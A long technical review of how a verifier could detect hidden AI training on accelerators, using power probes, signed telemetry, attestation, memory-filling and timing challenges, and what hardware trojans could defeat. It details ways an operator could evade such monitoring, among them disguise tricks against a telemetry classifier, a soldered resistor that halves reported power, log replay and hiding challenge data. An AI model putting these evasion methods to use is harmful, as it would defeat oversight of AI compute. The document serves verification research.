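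Smoothing in software is harder to get around. The 100-megawatt cluster, with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators, runs a small program that fills the pauses in training with useless arithmetic. This program can draw nearly 800 watts on each accelerator and gives way when the real work needs the arithmetic units. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that it completely removed the pulses from training and slowed applications by less than 3 per cent. That overhead is far smaller than that of the disguises on the H200, and moving the meter doesn't help, because the accelerator itself draws the extra power.

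In the simulations, however, the tracker still caught every run when *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* raised the power during the pauses. The difference may come from the simulation, or the cluster's meters may have been too slow to record what was left of the pulses. Running the tracker on fast readings from a smoothed cluster would show which explanation is right.

The smoothing program might also fill the power dip during the optimiser update, when the arithmetic units have time to spare, which would remove the feature that made training easiest to recognise on the H200. Its useless arithmetic also complicates energy accounting, because an operator could blame it for energy used by hidden work. The verifier could treat the program as declared work and include it in the reference recording, but neither H200 study tested training with smoothing.

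### Heat and electromagnetic emissions

Besides a power meter, Kimpson and colleagues list an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera as sensors that could stand beside a rack.

Heat is a poor source of fingerprints, because metal and coolant take time to warm up. If a cooling plate responds over a time τ, it reduces a power swing of frequency f by a factor of:

1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

If τ is ten seconds, a one-second training cycle shrinks to about 1.6 per cent of its original size, and a millisecond dip practically disappears. Temperature could still show whether a rack was busy or idle, since those periods last much longer.

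Heat is more useful as a check on the power meter, because nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves as heat. Cooling water that flows at one litre a second and warms by 12°C carries away about 50 kilowatts, roughly the power of one rack in the 100-megawatt cluster. If the meter on such a rack read only 40 kilowatts for hours, the verifier could look for a second, unmetered power cable, although the heat would not reveal what the extra power was for.

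Electromagnetic emissions can carry much finer detail. The Rogowski coil already measures a magnetic field, but only around the cable it encloses. An antenna or magnetic sensor further away could also pick up signals from the chip and its voltage converters, which might reveal the clock speed needed for the energy ceiling. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used magnetic emissions to detect secret cryptocurrency mining on GPUs, and electromagnetic emissions to detect unexpected programs on small devices. In a crowded rack, signals from neighbouring accelerators would overlap, and the operator could add shielding or interference.

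Detailed recordings of these emissions could also let a spy steal the operator's model. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical emissions, so an operator would want a monitor that could not record that much detail. For supply current, this seems possible without losing much accuracy. When they reduced their recordings from ten million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. A slow sensor with a filter that both sides could inspect would give the verifier most of the information it needed while revealing much less to a spy.

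### From one accelerator to thousands

Both H200 studies used a single accelerator, so neither tested one probe on several at once. Kimpson's model was also thousands of times smaller than the 405-billion-weight Llama 3. One accelerator represents a cluster poorly, since a single A100's power changed by only a few watts out of about 370 over its training cycle because it had no other accelerators to wait for. The facility study covers the right scale, but only in simulation.

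The H200s in these studies are plug-in cards with their own supply cables, which are easier to reach than the power connections in more densely built machines. The amount of data is manageable if the sampling rate is low. At two bytes per reading, 10,000 accelerators sampled 38,000 times a second would produce 760 megabytes a second, compared with 200 gigabytes a second at the original rate.

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single accelerator, but 10,000 accelerators at that rate would produce over 1,100 an hour. The verifier could ignore brief, isolated alarms, since a large training run occupies many accelerators for weeks. It would then need to know how often false alarms coincide, for instance when a software update reaches the whole cluster at once.

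A commercial operator would also have more to declare, since it may serve many models, with prompts of every length and demand that changes through the day. Kimpson's reference covered only three activities of one model. The reference has to include every declared activity, and each addition widens the range of patterns that the monitor accepts. Kimpson did not measure how quickly this reduces the already small margin between permitted work and hidden training.

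## Measurements that the accelerator reports and signs

A verifier that used the accelerator's own telemetry would not need to fit a probe to every supply cable. It would also get some readings that no external probe can provide, such as how much memory is in use. But the readings would reach the verifier through equipment that the operator and the manufacturer control.

### From the sensor to the verifier

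Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several Nvidia graphics cards apart to find out how they measure power. On its way from the supply cable to the voltage converters, the current passes through a shunt resistor, a component with a very small known resistance. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current, and a small chip on the circuit board measures that voltage. The power sensor is therefore beside the die, not on it. (Some older and cheaper cards have no such resistor and estimate their power from the activity of their circuits.)

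The reading then passes through the accelerator's firmware to the driver on the host CPU. A monitoring program collects it through NVML, Nvidia's management library, and sends it to the verifier. The software also affects the reading. On some cards, a driver released in 2023 shortened the averaging period from one second to a tenth of a second, and later drivers changed it back.

Suppose the firmware signed every reading. The signature would protect only the later part of the route:

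| Stage | How somebody could change the reading | Would the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor and measuring chip, on the board | The operator solders on another resistor | No |
| Firmware, on the accelerator | The manufacturer programs it to report false values, or the operator breaks its protections | No |
| Driver, on the host CPU | The operator substitutes another number | Yes |
| Monitoring program, on the host CPU | The operator sends readings from an earlier job | Only if the verifier can tell when the accelerator signed them |
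| Network | The operator deletes some readings | Only if the readings are numbered |

Changing the resistor takes little skill. Some computer enthusiasts already do it so their cards can exceed the normal power limit. If the operator solders an identical resistor in parallel with the original, the combined resistance halves, and so does the voltage across it. The card then reports 350 watts when it is drawing 700.

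Nvidia sells nothing that closes the route to a determined operator. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which Converge Digest (2026) reported as generally available in May, collects telemetry from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems through a program that runs on the host. Nvidia describes the service as optional and installed by the customer. That suits a company looking after its own machines, but an operator that wanted to hide work could alter the program or leave it out. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, anyone with enough control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

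### Device keys and attestation

The accelerator signs its measurements with a private key that should never leave the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, and the manufacturer provides a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine device.

Current accelerators use these keys mainly for attestation. The word "measurement" has an unusual meaning here: it is a hash of some software or firmware, not a reading of a physical quantity. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the usual sequence for Hopper chips such as the H100:

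1. The verifier chooses a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and requests a report.
2. The driver passes the request to a management processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements.
3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate and checks that it is genuine and still valid.
4. It uses the certificate to check the signature on the report.
5. It compares the measurements of the driver and the card's start-up firmware with reference values.

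The nonce prevents the operator from sending an old report, because it would contain the wrong number. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of this process, including whether the nonce matched, which driver and firmware versions the machine has, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values.

A match is informative only if the verifier knows which parts of the software the hash covers. The developer was asking which parts of the driver it covers.

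Most of the steps also depend on Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence sends its signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service for checking. Intel offers a service that attests a CPU and a GPU together, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and cannot issue a result when Nvidia's service is unavailable. The reference values also come from an Nvidia server, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. A verifier could do the comparison on its own computers, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values. This is acceptable if the verifier distrusts only the operator, but not if it also distrusts Nvidia, which made the chip, vouched for the key and supplied the reference values.

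The keys are also not protected against every attacker. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* points out that Nvidia does not claim its protected computing mode can withstand advanced physical attacks.

### What a signature on a reading would prove

Attestation shows what software is on an accelerator, but not how busy the accelerator was. To show that, the firmware would also have to sign the telemetry. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* finds no built-in sealed log even on the H100, so the rest of this section describes a proposed design.

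Every second, the firmware could write and sign a record containing a serial number, the latest readings and a hash of the previous record. If the operator changed a reading, the signature would no longer verify. If the operator deleted record 501, the hash in record 502 would not match record 500. To stop the operator from replaying last month's log, the verifier could send a new nonce every minute and require it in the next record.

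The log would be small. The signature method that Nvidia (2025) lists for its network devices produces 96-byte signatures. Adding nine readings, a hash and a serial number would bring each record to about 200 bytes. At one record per second each, 10,000 accelerators would produce 2 megabytes a second, compared with 760 megabytes a second from the slow current probes described earlier.

A valid signature proves that the signer had access to the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A fresh nonce also proves that the signing happened recently. Neither proves that the reading is true. In the example of the extra resistor, the firmware is genuine, the key is safe and the nonce is correct, so every cryptographic check passes even though the accelerator signs "350 watts" while drawing 700.

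The operator could also forward the nonce to a different accelerator that is doing permitted work. The report would then be accurate, but about the wrong chip. The certificate identifies the chip that signed, so the verifier can catch this if it knows which chip is in which machine. Someone would have to check this in person and make sure it stayed true.

### Nine readings a second

A verifier can learn a good deal from the readings if they have not been falsified. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVML provides on any recent Nvidia GPU: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They sampled these once a second, which does not noticeably slow the workload.

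The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which were disguised. The rest were 352 inference runs and 185 runs of non-AI work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

The number of operations per byte fetched from memory, a simpler measure, did not reliably separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference on an H100, and 35 per cent fell within the range typical of training. They therefore looked at how the readings changed over time, calculating 166 quantities from each window of up to a minute. A random forest used these quantities to label the window as training or something else.

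The classifier was right on 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows from held-out runs. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, none of them training, it would wrongly flag about 310 at any moment. The verifier could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight types of GPU, it was at least 99 per cent accurate for undisguised work on the ninth. All nine were Nvidia's, so a verifier watching Huawei's accelerators would have to collect its own training examples.

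### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, covering twenty families of disguise over five rounds. The classifier always caught disguises it had been trained on. The more relevant test left one family out of the training data. For instance, one disguise imitated something else by continually adjusting how hard the chip worked. The original classifier never caught it, but one trained on the other disguises caught it 80 per cent of the time.

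In the last round, the evader could inspect the previous round's classifier. That classifier used five-second windows, so one trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two windows, which kept training to less than half of each. Another was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the work and pause training whenever the copy's output pointed to training. With such tricks, the evader escaped the old classifier up to 94 per cent of the time.

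After retraining on the other disguises from that round, the classifier detected 87 per cent of full-model training diluted with other work, and 43 per cent of diluted low-rank adaptation. Rahman and Tajdari treat this round as disastrous for the verifier, as if a developer had stolen the classifier. But the evader had studied the version before the one it was tested against. A state that stole the newest version could presumably evade detection more often than these figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether repeated rounds would eventually favour the verifier.

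Training across several GPUs was much easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised multi-GPU training, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The chips have to exchange data, which adds a pattern for the evader to hide. The experiments used at most one server with eight GPUs. The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard programming framework, but a state could write its own low-level programs instead.

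Rahman and Tajdari also argue that effective disguises use too much computation to be practical for a frontier developer. Their heaviest dilution ran twenty batches of inference for each batch of training. If a training batch takes three times the computation of an inference batch, training gets 3/23 of the accelerator's computation and takes nearly eight times as long. That slowdown would be prohibitive if the inference were only camouflage, but a company with millions of chatbot users has to run inference anyway, so it would lose less.

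### The guarantees the classifier needs

All these results assume that the nine readings are genuine. This is realistic for a cloud company checking its customers, who control their own programs but not the host or the hardware. An operator that owns the machines can simply send false numbers, so Rahman and Tajdari require three hardware guarantees before the results apply to it:

- The monitoring program reads the counters from a source the operator cannot tamper with.
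- The accelerator signs the telemetry with a key built into its hardware, and nonces prevent the operator from replaying old readings.
- The machine checks the monitoring program and its classifier when it starts, so the operator cannot substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

A separate monitor could protect the classifier by running it on a device that both sides have inspected, but it cannot protect the readings before they reach that device. To protect them there, Rahman and Tajdari suggest protected firmware on the GPU, which would mean trusting the accelerator again. The firmware also would not prevent false readings from an altered resistor, because they would already be false when the firmware received them.

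### Counters for each kernel

Nine readings a second give a coarse record, because the chip can run many kernels between readings. A kernel is a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used the GPU's performance counters to record what each kernel did.

These counters can indicate a model's size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, or 34 megabytes at two bytes each, and the kernel that multiplies by them has to load them all. A smaller model would load less. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, tests both a minimum and a maximum size. The minimum protects a customer who has paid for a large model from being served a smaller one. The tests for the maximum include an attacker who splits large layers into several smaller multiplications to make the model look small. Both checks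 could matter in an agreement restricting which models a state could run.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy and slows the work by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a one-second job would take 13 to 54 seconds. They describe the task as telling families of inference apart, but the published code tests claims about model size, so the accuracy figure may not apply to those claims. Wave's accuracy is also not comparable with that of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which separates training from everything else.

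The slowdown comes from Nsight Compute, a tool that programmers use to find faults in kernels. It is too slow to run continuously, but a verifier could profile a sample of the work. Profiling one thousandth of it would add between 1.2 and 5.3 per cent to the total running time. However, the operator would notice a fifty-fold slowdown immediately and could run only declared work until the profiling stopped. The counters also reach the verifier through the operator's host, so they need the same protection as the nine simpler readings.

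### How accurate the power readings are

Even a sensor that nobody has tampered with has errors. Nvidia's documentation said power readings were accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. The error was proportional to the power and usually within 5 per cent, which would be 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts. This is probably because the resistors vary by a few per cent from card to card.

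The meter used for comparison had a rated accuracy of half an ampere, which is 4 per cent of the current at 150 watts and 2 per cent at 300 watts, so some of the disagreement at low power may have come from the meter. For any one card, however, the two instruments' readings had an almost perfectly linear relationship, so a card that reads 4 per cent low at one power level will read about 4 per cent low at another.

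The timing of the readings can cause much larger errors. An A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only the last 25, leaving a gap of 75 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short program four times, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. With a load that repeated about every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same gap, although the chip also reports a one-second average.

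Yang and colleagues reduced the error to below 5 per cent by inserting short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of the program. A verifier can hardly insert such delays in somebody else's training run. Researchers also commonly repeat a program until it runs far longer than normal, because Nvidia GPUs still provide only about ten new values a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

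An operator might exploit the unmeasured time. If an A100 drew 400 watts during the 75 unmeasured milliseconds and 100 watts during the measured 25, its average would be 325 watts, but its sensor would report 100. Users cannot choose when the sensor measures, but an operator could shift the timing of its work until the reported power fell. Real training would be awkward to split up this way, and an external meter would record the higher power.

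### Comparing the reports with a meter

Rahman and Tajdari made such a comparison on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card. An ordinary smart plug measured the whole computer's power once a second while NVML reported the card's. For 13 undisguised workloads, the best fit was:

power at the plug ≈ 0.97 × reported power + 76 W

The typical scatter around this line was 38 watts. If the card drew 300 watts but reported 100, the verifier would expect about 173 watts at the plug and measure about 367, a difference of five times the scatter. If the card reported 280, the difference would be 19 watts, too small to distinguish from the scatter. Much of the scatter presumably came from the rest of the computer, so a meter on the card's own supply should show less of it.

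The plug also recorded power use that the GPU's telemetry left out. Four families of disguise made the CPU work hard, so the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for undisguised AI and scientific work. In a data centre, unexplained CPU activity might justify a closer look.

A cross-check therefore exposes large falsifications of reported power, whether they come from a busy chip reporting itself as idle, a log replayed from a much lighter job, or an altered resistor. It can also protect an honest operator from a false accusation. If a manufacturer's firmware reported 600 watts when the chip drew 400, the operator could use the meter's reading to show that the report was wrong.

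Small understatements of power are harder to detect on one accelerator but may be detectable across a cluster. Five per cent of the power of 10,000 H100s is 350 kilowatts, enough to run 500 more at full load. Ordinary measurement errors differ between cards and should partly cancel, but an operator that took 5 per cent off every report would lower the total by the full 5 per cent, which a meter for the cluster might reveal. The verifier could also compare each card with a meter when monitoring begins. Since an unaltered card's error stays proportional to its power, a later change in the proportion would suggest that somebody had altered the card.

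These comparisons check only power, the one reading of the nine that the verifier can get from its own meter. An operator can measure its power as well as the verifier can, so it could report power truthfully and invent the other eight readings. To make them convincing, it could record many permitted jobs and copy the eight readings from the job whose power best matched that of the hidden work. These readings would be consistent with each other because they came from a real job. The operator would have to match only one power reading a second, so finding a suitable recording might not be difficult.

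External equipment could check some of the remaining readings too. A bus interposer could count the PCIe traffic, the coolant's temperature would show whether the chip was as cool as it reported, and an antenna might one day reveal the clock speed. No sensor outside the package can measure how much of the HBM is in use, so if the accelerator reports that 60 of its 80 gigabytes are empty, the verifier has to find a way to make the operator fill them.

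## Testing the accelerator with timed memory and computation tasks

One way to fill those 60 gigabytes is to send the accelerator random numbers and keep asking for some of them back. If a hidden model occupies the same memory, the operator has to keep the numbers somewhere else, so the answers arrive late.

Probes and taps passively record whatever the operator chooses to run. In an active challenge, the monitor sets a task that a busy or full accelerator couldn't finish in time, and measures the response time with its own clock. Scher and Thiergart distinguish affirmative claims about what a chip was doing from negative claims about what it could not have been doing. A full memory supports the negative claim that the chip had no room for a large training run, however efficiently it ran the declared work.

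### Filling memory with random data

The numbers have to be random because nobody can compress random data. If the operator discards 6 of the 60 gigabytes to make room for something else, 50 requests for randomly chosen pieces have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of all missing the discarded data.

Sending so much data is slow. *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo Design's report on its first experiments, estimates that a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take two to three hours to fill the 500 terabytes in a rack. The monitor could instead send a short random seed and have the machine generate the data from it. But then the operator could discard the data and regenerate any piece on request, so regenerating a piece has to take longer than the deadline allows.

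Amodo Design used a method from Bursuc and colleagues' *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). The machine calculates the value for each memory location n by hashing n together with the values at several earlier locations:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

To regenerate one discarded value, the operator first has to regenerate the values it depends on, and so on back through the chain. The method is secure if this takes more hashes than the operator can compute before the deadline. Amodo Design's CPU computed 40.9 million hashes a second, which is 40,900 within an assumed deadline of one millisecond. The firm therefore chose a structure in which regenerating any value takes at least 65,536 hashes.

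The machine also has to compute many intermediate values that it then throws away. Filling 130 gibibytes with a single structure would take 61 hours and about 9 trillion hashes to produce 4.4 billion usable values. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces makes this much faster. From tests on an H200 server, Amodo Design estimates that filling all the HBM and ordinary memory in a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes.

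### Wiping memory between jobs

Filling the memory also erases its previous contents. If the verifier requires a wipe between jobs, a half-trained hidden model can't remain in the machine. The operator would have to save it elsewhere and bring it back through links that the verifier can tap.

Cloud companies already clear memory between customers to protect one customer's data from the next. Habana's *Memory Scrub Verification Tool* checks that a Gaudi accelerator has cleared its HBM during startup, but the check relies on the manufacturer's own software and hardware.

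A wipe for a distrustful verifier has to cover everything at once, or the operator could move the hidden model from one disk or tray to another as the wipe proceeds. Disks are the main obstacle because they are slow to fill. Amodo Design's one-terabyte drive had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and took 95 minutes to fill. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours, whereas a 43-minute wipe once a day would use 3 per cent of the machine's time. Keeping the disks outside the trays would help keep the wipe short, but Amodo Design has yet to work out how such a data centre would look. Network switches also contain memory, and the firm doesn't yet know how to wipe it.

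Some memory must hold the operating system and drivers during the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo Design wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. Amodo Design thinks a stripped-down system could leave less than one gibibyte unwiped on larger machines. One gibibyte can still store about 540 million two-byte weights, which is too few for a large model but could be enough for the added weights of a low-rank adaptation.

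### Timing access to memory

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared and colleagues, tests whether such challenges could work when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. In the main memory test, the challenger places a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's HBM. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends fresh random numbers, which the GPU has to combine with the stored block using Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory access. The challenger times the reply.

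Monfared and colleagues compared a block in HBM with one in the host's memory, which the GPU could reach only over PCIe. In 550 measurements, the two cases differed by over 350 milliseconds. They then ran language models of different sizes on the same GPU. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed so much memory that part of the block spilled into the host's memory, and the answers came visibly later.

In ten-minute trials, the test had a negligible effect on power use and the declared model's speed. Its main drawback is that the operator can't use the 60 gigabytes of memory for anything else.

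These results show that the signal exists, but not how well it would catch a cheater. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold and measured no error rates, and they describe the tests as indicators of use, not proofs. An operator could also evict only part of the block. If the delay is proportional to the amount evicted, evicting a tenth would add about 35 milliseconds, which could be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in response times.

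### Timing arithmetic

A timed calculation tests how much of the chip's speed is available. Monfared and colleagues tried three kinds of calculation, which load different parts of the chip.

The first is a hash puzzle, in which the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. Only trial and error works. If the GPU makes R attempts a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time is:

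average time = 1 ÷ (R × p)

Hidden work that halves R therefore doubles the average time. But individual times vary so much that the average over 20 puzzles still has a standard error of about 22 per cent. Detecting a 10 per cent slowdown would take hundreds of puzzles.

Repeated squaring gives steadier times. The GPU squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and repeats this about a million times. Extra processors can't speed this up, because each step needs the previous result. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can reach the final result in fewer steps, so the operator must not know them.

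The third task multiplies two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices on the H100's tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic. The multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations, or roughly 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak 16-bit rate. The challenger checks the product with Freivalds' test.

In all three cases, a language model running on the same GPU delayed the answers. But an operator could pause its hidden work whenever a challenge arrived and resume it afterwards. To prevent this, the monitor would have to send challenges continuously, which takes capacity away from the declared work. In the trials, continuous hashing and squaring noticeably slowed the declared model, and all three tasks raised power use. Memory challenges are harder to evade by pausing, because a paused training run still occupies memory.

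Continuous arithmetic suits a chip that the operator says is idle better. An informal research note, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, combines it with a memory challenge. The accelerator fills 99 per cent of its memory with data that are slow to regenerate. The monitor then sends a stream of short random numbers. The accelerator expands each number into a string as long as the stored data and uses that string to choose which stored bits to add up. It returns only whether the total is odd or even. A guess is right half the time, so the monitor needs many correct answers in a row.

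The note warns that it probably contains major errors. It also leaves open whether the scheme would work on an H100, because a CPU might do part of the calculation quickly enough to help. Using matrix multiplication instead would give the GPU a larger advantage over the CPU.

### How much room is left on an H100

Suppose an H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM runs a declared model with 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. Allow another 4 gigabytes for intermediate results and add the 60-gigabyte challenge block:

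80 − 14 − 4 − 60 = 2 gigabytes left

Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's values. Without the block, the operator would have 62 gigabytes free, enough to train a hidden model with nearly 4 billion weights. The block lowers that limit to about 125 million weights.

To train a hidden model with 3 billion weights, the operator needs 48 gigabytes, so it has to move 46 gigabytes of challenge data elsewhere. When a challenge requires the whole block, it has to fetch them back:

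| Where the 46 gigabytes are | Speed, gigabytes a second | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own HBM | 3,000 | 0.015 s |
| A neighbour's HBM, over NVLink | 450 | 0.10 s |
| The host's memory, over PCIe | 64 | 0.72 s |
| Another server, over a 400-gigabit link | 50 | 0.92 s |

These are peak speeds in one direction. In D-Robotics' *GPU Test Report* (2026), one server reached 55.5 of the 64 gigabytes a second over PCIe, which would lengthen the 0.72-second transfer to 0.83 seconds. A neighbouring accelerator is the best hiding place because using it would add less than a tenth of a second. The monitor should therefore challenge all the linked accelerators at once, so that none has spare memory.

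The operator could also leave the challenge data in place, keep the hidden training run in the host's memory, and pass it through the 2-gigabyte gap in pieces. Moving 48 gigabytes in and out would take about 0.75 seconds, because PCIe carries data in both directions at once. If a training step takes ten seconds of arithmetic, the transfers would slow it by less than a tenth, although the lack of space for intermediate results would probably slow it further. The memory challenge would not reveal this, so the verifier would have to fill the host's memory too or watch the PCIe bus.

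A 60-gigabyte block would leave no room for a declared model with 70 gigabytes of weights, but the weights themselves could serve as most of the challenge data. Cankaya suggests asking for parts of whatever the operator claims to have in memory, though someone who has the weights must check the answers. Intermediate results are harder to challenge because they change constantly. Cankaya says that designing a general protocol that lets mostly normal work continue is an open problem.

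### What the verifier has to know

Every deadline depends on the accelerator's true speed. A chip faster than its specifications could finish a timed calculation early and use the remaining time for hidden work. It could also regenerate discarded data. In Amodo Design's example, the 65,536 hashes needed are only 1.6 times what the tested processor could compute in a millisecond, so a secret hashing circuit more than 1.6 times as fast would defeat the test. Such a circuit might be much easier to hide than a chip faster at everything. The verifier could demand more hashes, but filling the memory would then take longer.

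The verifier also needs to know the true size of the memory. If an "80-gigabyte" accelerator secretly had 96, the operator could fill the declared 80 and pass every test. The other 16 gigabytes would be enough to train a model with a billion weights. Ten thousand such chips would have 160 terabytes of hidden memory, although training one large model across them would require gradient traffic that the verifier could tap. Inspectors might find the extra capacity by opening a sample of packages and examining the memory dies. Storage can have hidden capacity even when nobody intends to cheat, and Cankaya asks how an operator might exploit the part of a flash drive that nobody can erase.

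The challenge must also reach the right machine, and no faster machine may answer in its place. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), the idea of proving erasure with software dates from 2010, and until 2019 every such protocol assumed that the device had no outside contact during the test. Bursuc and colleagues replace that assumption with distance bounding, which uses a short deadline to rule out help from far away. Light can travel 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond deadline would not rule out help from a server in the next rack.

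A deadline of about a microsecond might reveal whether a machine is fetching data from another server instead of reading its own memory. Cankaya estimates that a machine reads its own ordinary memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. The network card's timing typically varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so a well-placed monitor should be able to distinguish the two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this from anywhere on the network. Earlier systems mostly put the timer very close to the memory. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), which tests a small ARM processor, reliably detected malicious code consisting of a single added instruction, but a data-centre accelerator is far more complicated. The verifier could avoid the timing problem by physically disconnecting the machine during a wipe.

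Monfared and colleagues try to exclude some helpers by including calculations whose rounding errors depend on the GPU model. A different kind of chip would give the wrong answer, but an identical GPU elsewhere would pass. They accept this limitation, but a verifier checking how each accelerator was used could not accept it.

Challenges also have to be frequent and hard to predict. If the wait between challenges is random and lasts up to two minutes, an operator that misuses the memory for one second straight after a challenge has a 1 in 120 chance of being caught by the next one. If it does this after every challenge, it has about a 98 per cent chance of being caught within 500 attempts. Those attempts would take around eight hours and gain the operator only 500 seconds of hidden work, some of which it would spend moving data.

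If the verifier distrusts the manufacturer, it can no longer rely on the published speed or memory size. The premise about helpers also becomes weaker, because the manufacturer could hide a processor or extra memory inside the accelerator's package, too close for the monitor to detect by timing. Because the verifier still controls the random data and the schedule, a correct, timely answer would show that the machine had stored the challenge data or could regenerate them quickly. It would not show how much memory and computing power remained for hidden work.

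## Whether a trojaned accelerator makes a trustworthy monitor useless

A manufacturer that hides a processor inside the package has built a hardware trojan, and a monitor with a perfectly accurate clock may still miss it. Similar doubts apply to the other kinds of evidence. Together they make an argument against watching an untrusted chip from outside at all:

1. The monitor learns about the accelerator only from signals that the accelerator produces.
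2. A trojan can give those signals any form its designer chooses.
3. So the monitor's conclusions are no more trustworthy than the accelerator, however trustworthy the monitor is.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. The first is close to true. A monitor has some information of its own, such as the random numbers in a challenge and the time on its clock, but it always compares this information with something from the accelerator. The second premise is a much stronger claim. A trojan's designer controls the chip's circuits, but physics and the needs of whoever uses the results limit what those circuits can do. These limits affect some signals much more than others.

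### What a trojan can and cannot change

The objection is right about telemetry and attestations, because the manufacturer can program the chip to sign false ones. Altered firmware would be enough to do this, even without a trojan. Baker and colleagues point out that finding such firmware may require opening the chip and scanning the memory that holds its start-up code, which manufacturers often write permanently into the silicon. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that if an operator can forge telemetry, no improvement to the classifier will help.

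Recomputed results are much harder to falsify. If the accelerator returns a wrong product and the verifier repeats the multiplication on a sound machine, the two answers differ, whatever the trojan did. But a sound machine may be hard to find, because the verifier may want to re-execute the work on the same model of accelerator, which may contain the same trojan. If the trojan's trigger is in the declared inputs, both accelerators receive it and may make the same error, so their results would match. Withholding the declared result from the second machine, as Cankaya proposes, would not prevent this.

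Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its program to run on the verifier's own kind of chip. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a trojan must then leave the results exactly right to avoid a mismatch. The verifier could also emulate the suspect chip in software. One of their interviewees estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, so emulating one second of work would take the equivalent of nearly three hours.

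Cankaya describes an older design, SAFER PATH, in which a small trusted part manages a program that runs on many untrusted processors. Its designers wanted those processors to differ physically so that one trojan would not affect them all, but their prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA. None of these methods reveals extra work, because an accelerator can return every declared result correctly while also running something else.

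Energy use is easier to exaggerate than to hide. A trojan can waste power in spare circuits, but the accelerator can't draw less than its circuits use. A hidden battery would only change when the accelerator draws power, because the battery would have to recharge through the same meter. Kimpson and colleagues treat only high readings as suspicious, since hidden work can only add energy.

Secret circuits that use less energy per operation would still make the verifier's floor too high, but the verifier might detect them from unexpectedly low readings. Suppose the verifier believes that a 16-bit operation on an A100 takes at least 1.10 picojoules and that the chip's overhead is at least 60 watts. The chip should then use at least 730 kilojoules in an hour with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ declared operations.

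If the secret circuits need only half as much energy per operation, the declared work would bring the reading to about 470 kilojoules. Re-execution would support the claim that the work was genuine, so the low reading would suggest that the floor was wrong. To keep the circuits secret, the operator would have to use up the missing 260 kilojoules every hour. Hidden work would do that, so checking for low readings wouldn't stop an operator that ran enough of it. But even with no hidden work to run, the operator could never run only the declared work on the efficient circuits without risking exposing them.

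The same restriction applies to the pattern of the current. A trojan can fill a dip with useless activity, as power-smoothing software already does, but it can lower a sustained peak only by slowing the work down or spreading it out. Gargiulo and Kulp think the main advantage of an external probe over telemetry is that the operator can't change the current without changing how the accelerator does the work.

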